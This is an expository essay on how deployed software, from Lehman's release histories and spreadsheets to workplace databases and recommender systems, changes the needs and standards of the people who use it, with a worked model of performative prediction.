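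The circularity in Lehman's E-type category affects how these studies classify software. Glibc mostly implements published standards, so it could be classed as P-type, but the researchers classed it as E-type because those standards, and the hardware it supports, had changed so much. Herraiz and colleagues discount the dormant projects in Koch's sample, arguing that software that doesn't evolve can't be E-type. Their concern about the sample is reasonable, since two-thirds of its projects had a single developer, but the argument is still circular.

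The feedback law, which matters most to the claim that software changes its own requirements, has the weakest support. Neamtiu and his co-authors tested it with Turski's formula. In all nine programs the number of modules correlated with the cube root of the release number, but almost any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. When they compared growth rates with those the formula implies over calendar time, most of the programs did not fit.

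Even a perfect fit would have shown nothing about users, because Turski's formula has no term for them. The only feedback in it is the effect of the program's size on the programmers' pace. Israeli and Feitelson didn't test the feedback law either, but assumed it held because of how Linux's users and developers work together. The glibc researchers left it out, along with the laws on self regulation and declining quality, because they couldn't compute "feedback mechanisms" or "quality" from the commit log.

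Lehman tied quality to user satisfaction, so a test of his law of declining quality should involve users. Neamtiu and his co-authors instead counted reported defects and found no upward trend. They acknowledge that they could have interviewed users, and that a popular program attracts more bug reports whether or not it is getting worse. In a 2008 review, Fernández-Ramil and colleagues concluded that defect counts in open-source projects tend to rise, which they took as possible support for the law. Neither result tests the part of the law about users' expectations, because a user whose standards have risen may have no defect to report.

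Suppose the hospital's appointment system gains 8,000 lines of code in its second year. The new code adds the field for interpreters, the report on the government's new maximum wait, the sorting of referrals by urgency and the offer of cancelled slots to other patients. Only the urgency sorting is an induced change, but a growth curve shows only the number of lines, so it would look the same if the hospital had asked for a longer report instead. The code contains no sign of the clerks' invented patients, because nobody changed the program to accommodate them.

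Some software changes are unrelated to what users need. In July 2001, a single commit to glibc touched 4,869 files because the library's licence had changed. So even very good evidence that software keeps changing doesn't confirm the proposed explanation that feedback from use drives those changes.

### Records of why requirements changed

Change requests are more promising than code because the person asking may give a reason, but the categories researchers use can hide it. Kemerer and Slaughter examined more than 25,000 changes to a financial system over more than twenty years, using types such as corrective, adaptive and perfective. Usually, corrective changes repair faults, adaptive changes fit the program to altered surroundings, and perfective changes improve it. A count of adaptive changes would combine those made for a new tax rule with those made for a new habit that users had picked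 up from the program.

The classes that Harker, Eason and Dobson proposed in 1993 come closer, at least in the version given in *Enduring and volatile requirements*, because consequential requirements roughly match induced changes. Sommerville defines the classes but doesn't count how many requirements fall into each. The consequential class can also overlap with his separate class of compatibility requirements, which depend on an organisation's other systems and processes. If the hospital's laboratory rearranged its work to suit the appointment system, and the appointment system then had to change to match, the new requirement would be both a consequential and a compatibility requirement.

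McGee and Greer sort changes by source into market, organisation, project vision, specification and solution. Ernst (2011) reports in *Software Requirements Change Taxonomy* that they used a case study to test whether this helps people monitor and manage change. The scheme makes sense for a project manager, who can improve a poor specification but can do very little about the market. But it has no separate category for changes that come from using the system. The request for urgency sorting would probably go under "organisation", alongside any changes that followed a hospital merger.

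Few studies count requirement changes by cause. *Causes of Requirement Change* (2013), a systematic review, found only five papers, reporting six studies, with empirical evidence on what causes requirements to change, among a large number of search results. The review classified causes as essential or accidental and looked at how often each arose in different phases of development. Neither classification separates changes induced by a system's use from changes with outside causes. Changes made before release also can't reflect use, unless people have tried a prototype or pilot version. The thesis *Investigating requirements volatility during software development projects* examines a single case in more depth, using change requests from two releases of an industrial project. This is too little evidence for even a rough estimate of the share of requirement changes that come from use.

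More change requests wouldn't be enough, because someone still has to identify the cause of each one. A clerk who asks for urgency sorting can report that the clinic is seeing more mild cases, but she may not know that family doctors are sending them because booking has become easy, so an analyst can't rely on her request to learn this. The analyst could compare the clinic with, for example, one that still takes referrals by phone. But that clinic has no software and files no change requests, so from its records its needs would appear never to change. Someone would have to visit to find out whether its staff had also begun to sort referrals by urgency, perhaps with coloured stickers in the diary.

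## The task-artifact cycle

Release histories show what programmers did to the code, whereas researchers in human-computer interaction started with the people doing the work. In their theory, an "artifact" is something people have made, usually a piece of software.

In 1981 John Carroll's group at IBM's Watson Research Center began studying secretaries learning to use word processors. Until then, the people editing text on computers had mostly been programmers revising code. Carroll recalls in *Evaluation, Description and Invention* (1988) that before anyone had finished analysing word processing, the industry had moved on to electronic mail and computer conferencing, and the newest prototypes accepted handwriting and speech.

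Nobody can evaluate a system that doesn't exist, so evaluations always come late. Carroll calls this the "evaluation dilemma". For instance, orderly "structured" programming was already established practice by the time an experiment on it was published in 1979. Participants studied a short program for 25 minutes and then had 20 minutes to write it out from memory. They made more mistakes when the program jumped about than when it was structured, though only one of the comparisons was statistically significant.

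In 1991 Carroll, Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson pointed out that designers study a task to build a tool for it, and the tool then changes the task. Late results are therefore often less useful, because people are no longer doing the same task.

### Once round the cycle with the spreadsheet

*The Spreadsheet* (Winograd, 1996) describes every step of the cycle in its history of the spreadsheet, though it doesn't use the term "task-artifact cycle".

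The original task was financial forecasting. An accountant ruled a ledger sheet with a row for each item and a column for each month, then worked out the profit under some assumption about sales. People often then wanted to try a different assumption. In a simple forecast with rows for sales, costs and profit over twelve months, changing monthly sales growth from 2% to 3% alters every figure after January, so the accountant had to recalculate 33 numbers. A programmable calculator made the arithmetic faster, but she still had a lot of button-pushing and copying to do.

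A designer could infer the requirements fairly directly from this task. Someone who changes an assumption should see the new results without redoing the sums, and the tool should look familiar to an accountant. Dan Bricklin's program VisiCalc put a ledger sheet on a microcomputer screen. Each cell could hold text, a number or a formula that referred to other cells. When the user changed one cell, the program recalculated the cells that depended on it.

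Financial software on mainframes, the large shared computers of the time, had kept accountants dependent on programmers. VisiCalc let people with no technical training build a financial model bit by bit and try out alternatives as they went. But it was less powerful than the mainframe software, and a user who needed the same long series of keystrokes every Monday had to retype it each time.

This changed the task of forecasting, which had involved a great deal of arithmetic. People could now spend that time thinking up possibilities and seeing how they turned out, which led to new requirements. VisiCalc's successor, Lotus 1-2-3, let users store a series of keystrokes as a "macro" and add conditions and menus to it. People in finance who had never thought of themselves as programmers began writing macros for their colleagues. Before long, professors were using spreadsheets to grade courses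 and builders were using them to keep track of materials, and each of these tasks could lead to further requirements.

### Which of these wants were new?

Fast recalculation met an existing need, since analysts were already redoing their forecasts on paper. The professor's need to add up marks was even older. Macros are a better candidate for a need that the software created, because people have no reason to automate keystrokes until they are typing them. But Winograd describes macros as bringing back some of the power of mainframe programming, so accountants may already have wanted some of that power and lacked a tool they could use.

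The wish to write programs may be the clearest case of a need created by a deployed system. Few accountants in 1975 are likely to have wanted to write formulas in their spare time. *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development* describes people with no particular interest in computers who chose to write their own spreadsheet programs, for reasons that went beyond their jobs or had nothing to do with them. The study attributes this largely to the appeal of watching the cells update.

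This history has no comparison group, and cheap desktop computers might have turned office workers into amateur programmers in some other way. But the spread of those computers can't be treated as entirely separate from the software, because Winograd credits Lotus 1-2-3 with bringing them into mainstream business.

The cycle also does not guarantee that a new want is worth satisfying. *Fact and Artifact* (2001) uses the history of word processing to argue that requirements drift as systems grow, and that this drift creates new needs, some of which may be inappropriate. For example, a manager who used to accept a plainly typed memo may come to expect three fonts and a border, which someone must then spend time adding.

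### The remedy: scenarios and claims

If a tool is going to change the task, designers should try to work out how before they build it. Carroll and Rosson proposed doing this in two stages.

Designers first describe the system as a set of scenarios, which are short stories about particular people using it for a particular purpose. A scenario for the hospital's appointment system might begin at ten past five on a Friday, with a family doctor looking at a rash that is almost certainly harmless. Her secretary has gone home, but the booking screen is already open, so the doctor refers the patient to be on the safe side. A list of functions would show only that doctors can book appointments, while the scenario also shows how easily they can now refer a patient over a slight doubt.

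The second stage is to write down claims, which are statements of the good and bad effects each feature is likely to have on people. Carroll (1997), in *Human-Computer Interaction*, writes that any system embodies claims about its users' needs, abilities and activities, whether or not anyone has stated them. His example is a programming tool that teaches beginners through animated demonstrations. The demonstrations may motivate learners and show them suitable goals. They may also make learners passive, or tempt them to try something too difficult or unproductive, such as altering the demonstration itself.

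A claims analysis of the hospital's system might contain these entries:

| Feature | Possible good effects | Possible bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors book in a few clicks | Referrals arrive sooner, and secretaries spend less time on the phone | Doctors refer milder cases, and the clinic loses the chance to ask questions during the call |
| The software assigns the earliest free slot | Nobody waits because a clerk forgot them | Urgent patients queue behind mild ones, and clerks invent patients to hold slots for emergencies |
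| The software texts the date to the patient | Patients know the date at once | Patients whose numbers are out of date never hear |

If the designers had written the first two rows before launch, they might have included a way to sort patients by urgency in the first version, though those rows are easy to write in hindsight.

Claims analysis works best for effects that follow from something already known about people, such as their tendency to do more of what has become easy. The clinic can also check its claims by counting mild referrals before and after launch. Designers can test some claims on a mock-up. Carroll describes how the industrial designer Henry Dreyfuss built a prototype aircraft interior in a Manhattan warehouse and hired enough "passengers" to fill it for ten hours, eating meals, stowing bags and using the lavatories. Such a test can find a bad door latch, but it wouldn't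 show whether people with comfortable seats start to fly more often.

Other effects are much harder to foresee. People came to use spreadsheets for far more than the financial tasks VisiCalc's creators had in mind, and designers can't analyse a scenario that hasn't occurred to them. Some effects also depend on habits that don't exist yet. Brown and Duguid (1994) argue in *Borderline Issues* that people who share a tool develop unnoticed resources around it as conventions form. In the clinic, a receptionist might judge how busy a day will be from how dark the page of the paper diary looks, a cue that nobody designed or would list as a feature to preserve.

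Even a good list of claims gives no probabilities. The table mostly lists what "may" happen, and an effect that touches one referral in a hundred gets the same space as one that doubles the clinic's workload. The list also depends on whom the designers think of as users. Carroll notes that making a job easier can reduce the skill it needs, and with it the worker's status, pay or even job security, and that workers may help design the change without foreseeing this.

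Carroll also asks who will do the work of writing everything down, since records of designers' reasons often help people who join the project later more than the people who write them. But designers often understand a problem only after trying to solve it. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the system behind Lehman's first growth curve, and concluded that designers should always "plan to throw one away". Throwing away a scenario wastes much less work than throwing away an operating system.

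### How the cycle differs from Lehman's account

Lehman studied what happens to a program in use by looking at its releases. The professor who grades a course with a spreadsheet would not show up in them, because no programmer had to change anything for her. An account of the task-artifact cycle also has to explain her new way of working. Conversely, the licence change that touched thousands of files in glibc would count as a change to the program but not to anyone's task.

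The cycle can also pass from one product to another. VisiCalc gave people a reason to want macros, and Lotus 1-2-3 supplied them. A study of VisiCalc's releases alone would miss the demand for macros or record only that a competitor had appeared.

Lehman's account suits large organisations better than the original task-artifact framework does, since his feedback loops run through managers, customers and whole businesses. Jiang, Carroll and Lee (2010), in *Extending the task-artifact framework with organizational learning*, acknowledge that the framework originally focused on individuals and small groups, and they extend it using theories of how organisations learn. The hospital case requires the extended version because the doctors who changed their habits worked in a different organisation from the clinic that had to sort the extra patients.

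The remedies also differ. Lehman and Ramil wanted developers to record and review their assumptions about the world. A claim states what the system will do to people, so a list of claims can include changes the system itself is expected to cause.

### Is there any history that wouldn't fit?

A determined historian can fit almost any sequence of events to the cycle, because every tool makes some things easier and others harder, most jobs change over ten years, and the historian decides where one task ends and the next begins. Carroll made a similar complaint in 1988 about other ideas in his field, including structured programming. He thought these ideas surely had empirical consequences but weren't falsifiable in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense.

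Defenders can reply that the cycle is a guide to where researchers should look, and that the individual claims are what researchers test. The claim "Learners will try to alter the demonstration" could easily be false, and watching twenty learners would give good evidence either way. This is a good defence of claims analysis but gives little support to the cycle, because a feature can have all its predicted side effects without anyone coming to want anything new. To test the cycle itself, researchers would have to choose the tools before knowing their histories, then compare people who got each tool with similar people who didn't. A popular tool would be a counterexample if its users' tasks and wants changed no more than everyone else's.

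Another weakness is that the cycle doesn't include a timescale. Usability engineers in the 1980s set measurable goals, for example that after half an hour's training, two-thirds of users should be able to produce a two-page business letter in under ten minutes with fewer than three errors. The cycle gives a reason to expect this goal to go out of date, perhaps because people start sending short electronic messages instead. But it doesn't indicate whether that will take six months or twenty years, or how much of the old task will survive.

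The best answer is that precise prediction has limits of its own. GOMS, a method from the same period, predicts how people will perform a routine task by breaking it into goals and small actions. Engineers applied it usefully to the scripts that telephone operators follow, but it didn't account for learning and worked best where the task stayed the same. Activity theory, a neighbouring approach, holds that people's tools transform their activities. Carroll asks whether anyone can turn it into a predictive engineering model, or whether part of its purpose is to draw attention to things that such models can't capture. Even if that is part of its purpose, a team still needs to know when to check its requirements again.

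### Goals that form while someone works with an AI assistant

The spreadsheet took years to go through this cycle. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that something similar can happen within a single session with an AI assistant. They use "target" to mean the standard a person uses to judge whether the result is a success, and argue that in some tasks this standard isn't settled until the person has seen what the assistant proposes.

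In their example, a user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop. She can change only the picture by asking for a brighter image, or change the procedure by asking for several rough versions first. After looking at the results, she realises that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. Her target has changed, so even an excellent picture of a modern coffee shop would now be a failure.

Fourati and colleagues distinguish three cases. A target is "revealed" if the user had it all along but couldn't express it, similar to the revealed needs that software engineers discover through prototypes. It is "refined" if a vague aim becomes specific while keeping its direction. It is "constituted" if the interaction forms or replaces the user's standard. A constituted target is an induced change if it wouldn't have arisen without the assistant, but the change takes minutes instead of years.

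They write the general idea as

G(t+1) = Φ(H(t))

where G(t+1) is the target in the next round, H(t) is everything that has happened so far, including the assistant's proposals, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into a target. Two users who start with the same target can therefore finish with different ones if the assistant shows them different things. For instance, two scientists might both want a clear chart of the same result. One assistant opens with very plain charts, the other with charts that colour-blind readers can use, and the scientists end up judging charts by simplicity and accessibility respectively.

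The equation describes this possibility but is not evidence for it. The paper places no restrictions on Φ, so a user whose taste never changes also satisfies the equation. The task-artifact cycle has the same problem.

One objection is that the café lover always preferred cosy places and merely lacked the words. Fourati and colleagues accept this for revealed targets but think it much less plausible when someone's whole standard changes, as when a designer who began by caring about elegance comes to care about accessibility. That seems right about how such a change feels, but an observer with only the transcript would struggle to tell a new standard from an old one that had never come up.

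They also consider an AI system that could predict where the user will end up and produce the café straight away. They reply that she might reject it, because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have won her over. If the system persuades her with a good explanation, they count the explanation as a compressed version of the same process. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it fits both rejection and acceptance after persuasion. Only a user who took the café immediately and without an explanation would be hard to explain, and they could still say she had a revealed target.

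Their argument that such prediction is difficult is also weaker than it looks, because the system only needs to predict the user's destination, and many paths may lead to the same café. In a simple model, they show that the chance of predicting the exact path falls exponentially with the number of rounds. With a 90% chance of being right in each round, for example, the chance of getting all of twenty independent rounds right is about 12%.

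The paper also warns of the opposite outcome, which it calls "target collapse". An assistant that keeps offering the same few options may lead different users to want similar things. So researchers would need to look both for similar users whose wants diverge and for different users whose wants converge.

Fourati and colleagues don't propose a way to measure any of this, but they list signs to look for, such as users rewriting their criteria or coming to prefer options they had ranked low. They accept that ordinary changes of mind could produce the same signs. Even if a conversation log predicts a user's final target much better than her opening request does, that wouldn't show that the conversation changed what she wanted, because her reactions may reveal tastes she had from the start.

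An experiment could avoid this problem by randomizing the sequence of proposals shown to scientists who begin with similar criteria. A random sequence contains no information about anyone's tastes, so if it predicts the criteria people finish with, the proposals must have affected those criteria. The researchers would have to measure the criteria by asking everyone to rate the same set of new charts. Comparing only the charts people chose wouldn't be enough, because someone who stops at the first acceptable chart will choose differently depending on the order, even if their criteria stay the same. A third group could browse a printed gallery to test whether any collection of examples would have the same effect as the assistant.

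Each group should then see what the others saw. If their ratings converge, the groups probably differed only in which possibilities they knew about. If the ratings still differ, even a month later when nobody is using the assistant, it is hard to argue that the assistant only uncovered what each scientist already wanted.

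## Field studies of workplaces after a new system arrives

An experiment like that would be hard to run on a whole office for two years. Researchers have instead gone into offices and factories after an installation, watched people work and asked what had changed. This lets them see how one change leads to the next, which a count of code or change requests doesn't show, but they rarely know what would have happened without the system.

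### A support desk and its database

Zeta, a pseudonym for an American software company, employed about fifty specialists to answer customers' technical questions by phone. In 1992 it replaced their awkward call database, Inform, with a tracking system built on Lotus Notes, a program for sharing records within a group. *Evolving with Notes* (Orlikowski, 1995) describes how the department worked two years later. Orlikowski did 37 interviews between July and December 1994, sat beside specialists as they took calls, and read the records they had written.

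Managers originally wanted just to be able to find out at five o'clock whether a client had phoned at two. Specialists had tended to enter calls in Inform only after closing them, and one manager thought about half were never entered.

The new system required specialists to log each step as they worked on a problem. The logs turned out to be useful for solving other problems, and in two years the collection grew from about 4,000 records to 35,000. Specialists' estimates of the share of calls they could resolve just by searching the records ranged from 35% to 75%.

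Managers could now see every open call, so they put junior specialists on the phones and gave each one a senior partner to take over difficult cases. Many juniors kept the difficult calls anyway, some because they didn't want to burden their partner and others because they wanted to learn. Managers then added an intermediary to find stuck calls and reassign them. The intermediary's need for up-to-the-minute records was an induced change, since the job existed only because such records had made the partnerships possible.

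The department also came to depend on the search function. When it once failed for two days, newer specialists came out of their offices asking what to do. A more experienced colleague wondered why they didn't just open the manual, but they had learned the job through the database and knew no other way to do it. The department now needed a reliable server, which was another change the system had induced.

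In other changes, users adapted to the system. Specialists still wanted trustworthy answers, so they learned one another's identifying codes and favoured records by careful colleagues. They also worded their own entries cautiously, because a client or another department might read them.

The need for conversation looks more like a revealed need. Once colleagues could help each other by adding notes to a record, one specialist noticed going two or three days at a time without talking to anyone. Staff began arranging meetings, breakfasts and lunches to make up for this. They had probably valued conversation all along, but the old system was so poor that they talked without having to arrange it.

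Meanwhile, the company was releasing new products and buying others, and the department had grown fivefold from ten specialists in 1990. One specialist said a paper trail mattered more "as we have gotten bigger". A department that had grown this much might have started documenting its calls whatever software it had, so some of the changes that seem to come from the software may have had other causes, though the interviews can't show how much.

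In *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, Orlikowski and Hofman sort the changes at Zeta into anticipated, emergent and opportunity-based ones. These categories are useful to a manager, but they are based on whether somebody planned the change, and the software can cause both planned and unplanned changes.

Zeta's overseas offices provide a rough comparison. They received the same system in 1993 and early 1994, but American specialists complained that colleagues abroad passed on calls without searching for an answer first. The software evidently wasn't enough to produce the American department's habits, and Orlikowski gives much of the credit for them to the department's cooperative culture.

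### Twenty-two surprises in a factory

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) comes closer to counting changes by cause. The researchers studied two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One used a laser to inspect tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. When the researchers interviewed the people involved, the first inspection machine had been running for eighteen months and the first placement machine for two years.

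The interviews turned up 27 problems that engineers had diagnosed and that were serious enough to repair. Five were known before installation. The other 22 surprised both the developers and the users.

| Source of the surprise | Problems | Closest kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| The factory had information that the designers lacked | 5 | Revealed need |
| The designers had the information but missed its relevance | 10 | Revealed need, or no change in need |
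| Users working with the machine wanted something different | 5 | Induced change, revealed need or user adaptation |
| People working on other parts of production changed something | 2 | Outside change |

In one case, the placing machine's camera couldn't determine its position on light yellow boards. The factory had sent the developers green sample boards, and nobody had thought to mention that the colour varied. In another, components slid sideways on the mounds of solder paste. The developers knew the factory used paste, but they had tested with adhesive tape because solder would have made the laboratory subject to rules on hazardous materials. Everybody had always wanted the components to stay in place, so the problem came from a false assumption.

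A better questionnaire would probably not have caught the yellow boards. A circuit board has weight, flexibility, chemical composition and many other properties, and colour became relevant only when the engineers chose a camera. Designers can't list all the assumptions that matter before they have a design. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, add that different settings contain different clues, which is a reason for engineers to visit the factory.

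One of the two outside changes was a decision to thin the plastic film on the boards, for reasons unrelated to the inspection machine. The machine's laser then began reflecting off the metal layers underneath.

The five problems that came from users are the most relevant to co-evolution and the hardest to classify. Operators of the placing machine had to correct the positions of components far more often than anyone had expected. Retyping coordinates was tedious, so they adapted by using an obscure command, several menus down, that moved a component by a chosen amount. Then they asked for an easier way to reach the command. They could hardly have wanted that before the machine existed, but people disliked tedious work long before then.

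So at most 5 of the 22 surprises (23%) involved an induced change in what users wanted. The figure comes from one small sample of faults. It excludes any new want that nobody reported as a problem, and it is weak evidence about office software.

Von Hippel and Tyre compare the designers with engineers building the first supersonic aircraft. Those engineers didn't know all the stresses the aircraft would meet, but they knew that nature wouldn't change during the project. The designers can't assume the same of factory users, because users keep solving problems of their own. Von Hippel and Tyre conclude that "one can never get it right". Their reasoning is sound, but five examples are weak support for "never".

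It may also be a mistake to ask whether the operators had wanted the shortcut all along. Von Hippel and von Krogh argue in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"* that people sometimes discover a need and its solution together, and can state the problem only afterwards. They offer examples rather than systematic evidence. If they are right, in some cases there is no clear answer to whether the system revealed the need or induced it.

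### Reused bins, museum boxes and customised software

When a company installs a system to get rid of paper, the paper that remains shows where people are still adjusting. In *Desktop Artifacts*, Rice and Schneider followed five employees of a calling-card business that received nearly 10,000 faxes a week. A trolley used to deliver the faxes to each desk, but the new system would scan them and show them on screen instead. The researchers interviewed the employees and photographed their desks on five visits between June and the following March, starting before the installation and ending after it.

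One customer service representative, Robin, eventually stopped receiving paper faxes. Her "hot bin", once used for urgent faxes, now held the day's work, and her in-tray stored papers for an important account. This was user adaptation, since she still needed to keep urgent and important things within reach. Sticky notes around the monitors gave instructions for functions the software didn't explain.

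The search function revealed a need that no one had recognised. Clients who phoned about a fax quoted a confirmation number containing the date, the time and the employee who had handled it, and everyone had come to rely on these numbers. The new system filed the fax under an unrelated serial number, so staff had trouble finding it. Five volunteers are too few to show how common such problems are, but the photographs record details that people would probably forget to mention.

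*Factors Influencing the Co-Evolution of Computer-Mediated Collaborative Practices and Systems* (Marty, 2005) draws on much fuller records. A university museum in Illinois had to move 45,000 objects to a new building, which its staff had never done before. They tracked the work with paper forms and simple databases, and revised these as they learned how to pack. Marty studied the museum from 1998 to 2002 and analysed 18 months of packing records in detail. He had every version of the databases, as well as logs of how people used them.

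The systems and the packing practices changed together, but it is hard to say how much of this change the systems induced. Staff were learning to use databases while also learning to move a museum, and the move would have revealed new needs even if they had used pencil and paper. Marty was also the museum's director of information technology, which gave him excellent access but meant that he was judging systems he was responsible for.

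The term co-adaptation comes from Wendy Mackay, whose 1990 MIT thesis is called *Users and Customizable Software: A Co-adaptive Phenomenon*. As Marty quotes her, people adapt to technology "but also adapt it for their own purposes". Mackay followed 51 users of a Unix system for four months. Many left the settings alone because customising took time away from work. Others changed the settings after an upgrade to make the new software behave like the old. A developer who saw only a burst of customising might mistake it for enthusiasm.

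### When adaptation happens

Tyre and Orlikowski studied when such changes happen in three manufacturing and service organisations. In *Windows of Opportunity* (1994), they argue that users explore and modify a new technology for a fairly brief period after installation. Routine then sets in, often with problems still unsolved. Later changes come in episodes, when something unexpected happens or a user makes a discovery. In a companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, they write that effort to make changes declines steeply after the first few months of use.

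In the factory study, most of the mismatches that had existed from the start came to light within a month of installation, while the improvements that grew out of users' own learning came later. Some of the less predictable developments at Zeta also came later. Specialists turned old calls into a training course, which let recruits start taking calls after five or six weeks instead of about eight. Other departments began asking for access to the database, so managers had to decide whom to trust with it. A researcher who left after three months would therefore see many revealed needs but miss much of the induced change.

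The bursts may depend less on the age of a technology than on the organisation's timetable. Orsoni (1996), in *Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments*, interviewed managers and employees in seven service units at MIT, including its mail service and three dining facilities. She found bursts there too, but the dining facilities made their changes during the summer and winter breaks, when few students were around. In a computer service, activity became almost continuous as the deadline for a videoconference room approached. Tyre supervised her, so this isn't a wholly independent test of the theory.

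The pattern also depends on how closely the observer looks. Suppose a hospital installs one new system every month, and staff make ten changes to each system in its first month and none afterwards. Anyone who watches a single system sees the changes stop after a month, but the hospital as a whole keeps making ten changes every month. Orsoni makes this point about adding up many technologies. When Weick and Quinn (1999) say that change looks more continuous from close up, they mean the small adjustments people make to their work all the time. *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time* (1996), Orlikowski's article on her two-year study, emphasises those adjustments. Her two accounts are compatible, since people can keep adjusting their work long after they have stopped modifying the tool. Notes was also much easier to reshape than a factory machine.

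A system may still fail to meet some users' needs during a quiet period. Orsoni describes how people under pressure to produce stop noticing problems and lower their standards to fit what the technology already does. Lehman, by contrast, expected familiarity to make users more demanding. None of these studies measured the same people's standards over time, so they don't show which effect is stronger. Either way, an analyst who surveys users in the eighth month may hear few complaints about problems that annoyed everybody in the first. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers in several leading Japanese organisations deliberately used the alternation between change and routine.

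### Housework and the rising standard of cleanliness

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives still worked such long hours after they had acquired washing machines and vacuum cleaners. Part of her answer was that the need itself rose, as families came to expect cleaner homes and clothes. When laundry meant carrying and heating water, people wore a shirt longer before washing it. Once a machine did the heavy work, they changed more often and had more washing to do.

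The sociologist Joann Vanek had published the figures behind this puzzle in 1974. American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. But constant hours don't prove that standards rose, because housewives may have taken over work that other people used to do. Suppose a housewife works 50 hours a week and a maid works 10. The family buys machines that save 10 hours and lets the maid go. The housewife still works 50 hours, even though the family's standards haven't changed. Cowan stressed that new technology had removed many of the chores of husbands, children and servants, and that laundry had moved back into the home from commercial laundries.

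Researchers disagree about how many hours women spent on housework and why standards of cleanliness rose. The economist Valerie Ramey re-estimated the hours in 2009, counting all women of prime working age rather than only full-time housewives. She found that their housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another twelve by 2005. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in 2000 that people cleaned more because they had learned that germs spread disease. If he is right, the higher standard arose largely independently of the appliances, which helped families meet it.

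Bittman, Rice and Wajcman compared homes with and without appliances using a 1997 Australian survey, and found that owning appliances rarely reduced the time women spent on housework. This fits Cowan's account, but it could also be because families with more washing to do have more reason to buy a machine. To separate Cowan's explanation from Mokyr's, a historian would need to know whether standards rose just as fast among families that had heard about germs but had no appliances.

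### Who decides that the new practice is better

The workplace studies have the same weakness in their comparisons, and the choice of sites adds another. Zeta was known to have installed its system successfully before Orlikowski arrived, while several other studies she cites found that similar software ran into difficulties. Her account therefore shows what can happen when people welcome a system, but not how often it does. One group of specialists began using the system in July 1992 and the other in September, which briefly made a comparison possible, but two months would have been too short to see most of what she later found.

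Marty gives practical reasons why good studies are scarce. Researchers can often get records from before and after an installation but not from the period in between, the changes are slow, and complicated software makes them hard to see. Someone who works at the site can overcome these problems but is somewhat less independent.

In nearly all of these workplaces, people inside the organisation judged the new practice, and those with authority over the system had the most say. Zeta's support department kept no formal measures of productivity. A manager said it was handling about 1,200 calls a month, roughly twice as many as a year earlier, without doubling its staff. She also thought specialists were closing calls faster, since they now closed half of them within a day, but she didn't know what the figure had been before. Another manager said the system no longer needed justifying because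 it had "moved into assumption mode".

People elsewhere in the company had different criteria. Quality assurance staff liked the linked system for tracking bugs, but the developers preferred their old one, which made the data easier to analyse. Some support specialists worried about managers reading their logs, while one called the logs a "brag record". Whyte (2010) re-examines Orlikowski's account of mutual adaptation and points out that organisations also depend on other organisations, which may be more powerful. A small customer may have to change its habits because it can't get a supplier to change the product.

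Over time, fewer people can also compare the old practice with the new. At Zeta, the specialist who was unimpressed by the server failure had learned the job before it depended on the database. Recruits had trained on simulated calls inside the system, while mentors corrected how they searched and what they wrote. If managers had asked whether the database was an improvement, those recruits could have said only that they couldn't imagine working without it.

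## Mathematical models of systems that change the people they learn from

Like the database that trained Zeta's recruits, an AI system that learns from its users can shape the standards by which they judge it. Mathematical models are useful for working out what would follow if people responded in a particular way, including which measurements would detect the change in their standards. The models can't show how common or strong this effect is.

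### A model that becomes accurate by changing taste

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that change what they predict.

Machine learning usually treats data as coming from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, D(θ), which describes the data that people would produce if developers deployed a model with adjustable settings θ.

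Retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the current model gave rise to, deploying the new one, and repeating. In symbols,

θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t))

where ℓ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is about a piece of data Z), E is an average, and argmin picks the settings that make the average smallest.

A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data its deployment produces would return the same model, because no other model would have a lower loss on that data. A model is at an optimal point if it has the lowest loss when developers judge each model on the data its own deployment would produce.

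Suppose the developers of a short-video app want the share of cookery videos to match what the average user wants. Out of every hundred videos, the average user wants 10 about cookery, plus half the number of cookery videos the app currently shows. The first version shows none.

| Version | Cookery videos shown | Cookery videos users then want | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
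| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves with each version and disappears at 20, since 10 + ½ × 20 = 20. The developers would then see that the model was perfectly accurate about the average user and no longer needed retraining, even though the app itself had produced half of that user's taste for cookery.

Accuracy tests can't reveal this change, because they compare the prediction with what users want now, and the two have moved together. An app that had only discovered an existing taste for 20 cookery videos would get the same perfect score. But in our example, people who had never used the app would want 10, so comparing them with users would show that the app had raised the number by 10.

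### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity of the data, ε, must be smaller than the strong convexity of the loss, γ, divided by its smoothness, β. Sensitivity limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. Strong convexity is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a small shift in the data can move the best model. Smoothness limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

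For squared error in the cookery example, γ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5, because each extra video shown raises the number wanted by half a video. The condition therefore holds, and each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point.

If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, successive versions would show 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3 cookery videos per hundred. The equation still has a stable point, at −50, but a negative number of videos is meaningless, and each retraining moves further away from it. The app would instead reach the ceiling of 100 and show only cookery videos. If users can't want more than 100 either, its prediction would then be exactly right, so even a runaway loop can end with perfect accuracy. Real users would probably get bored long before that, meaning the factor would fall as exposure rose.

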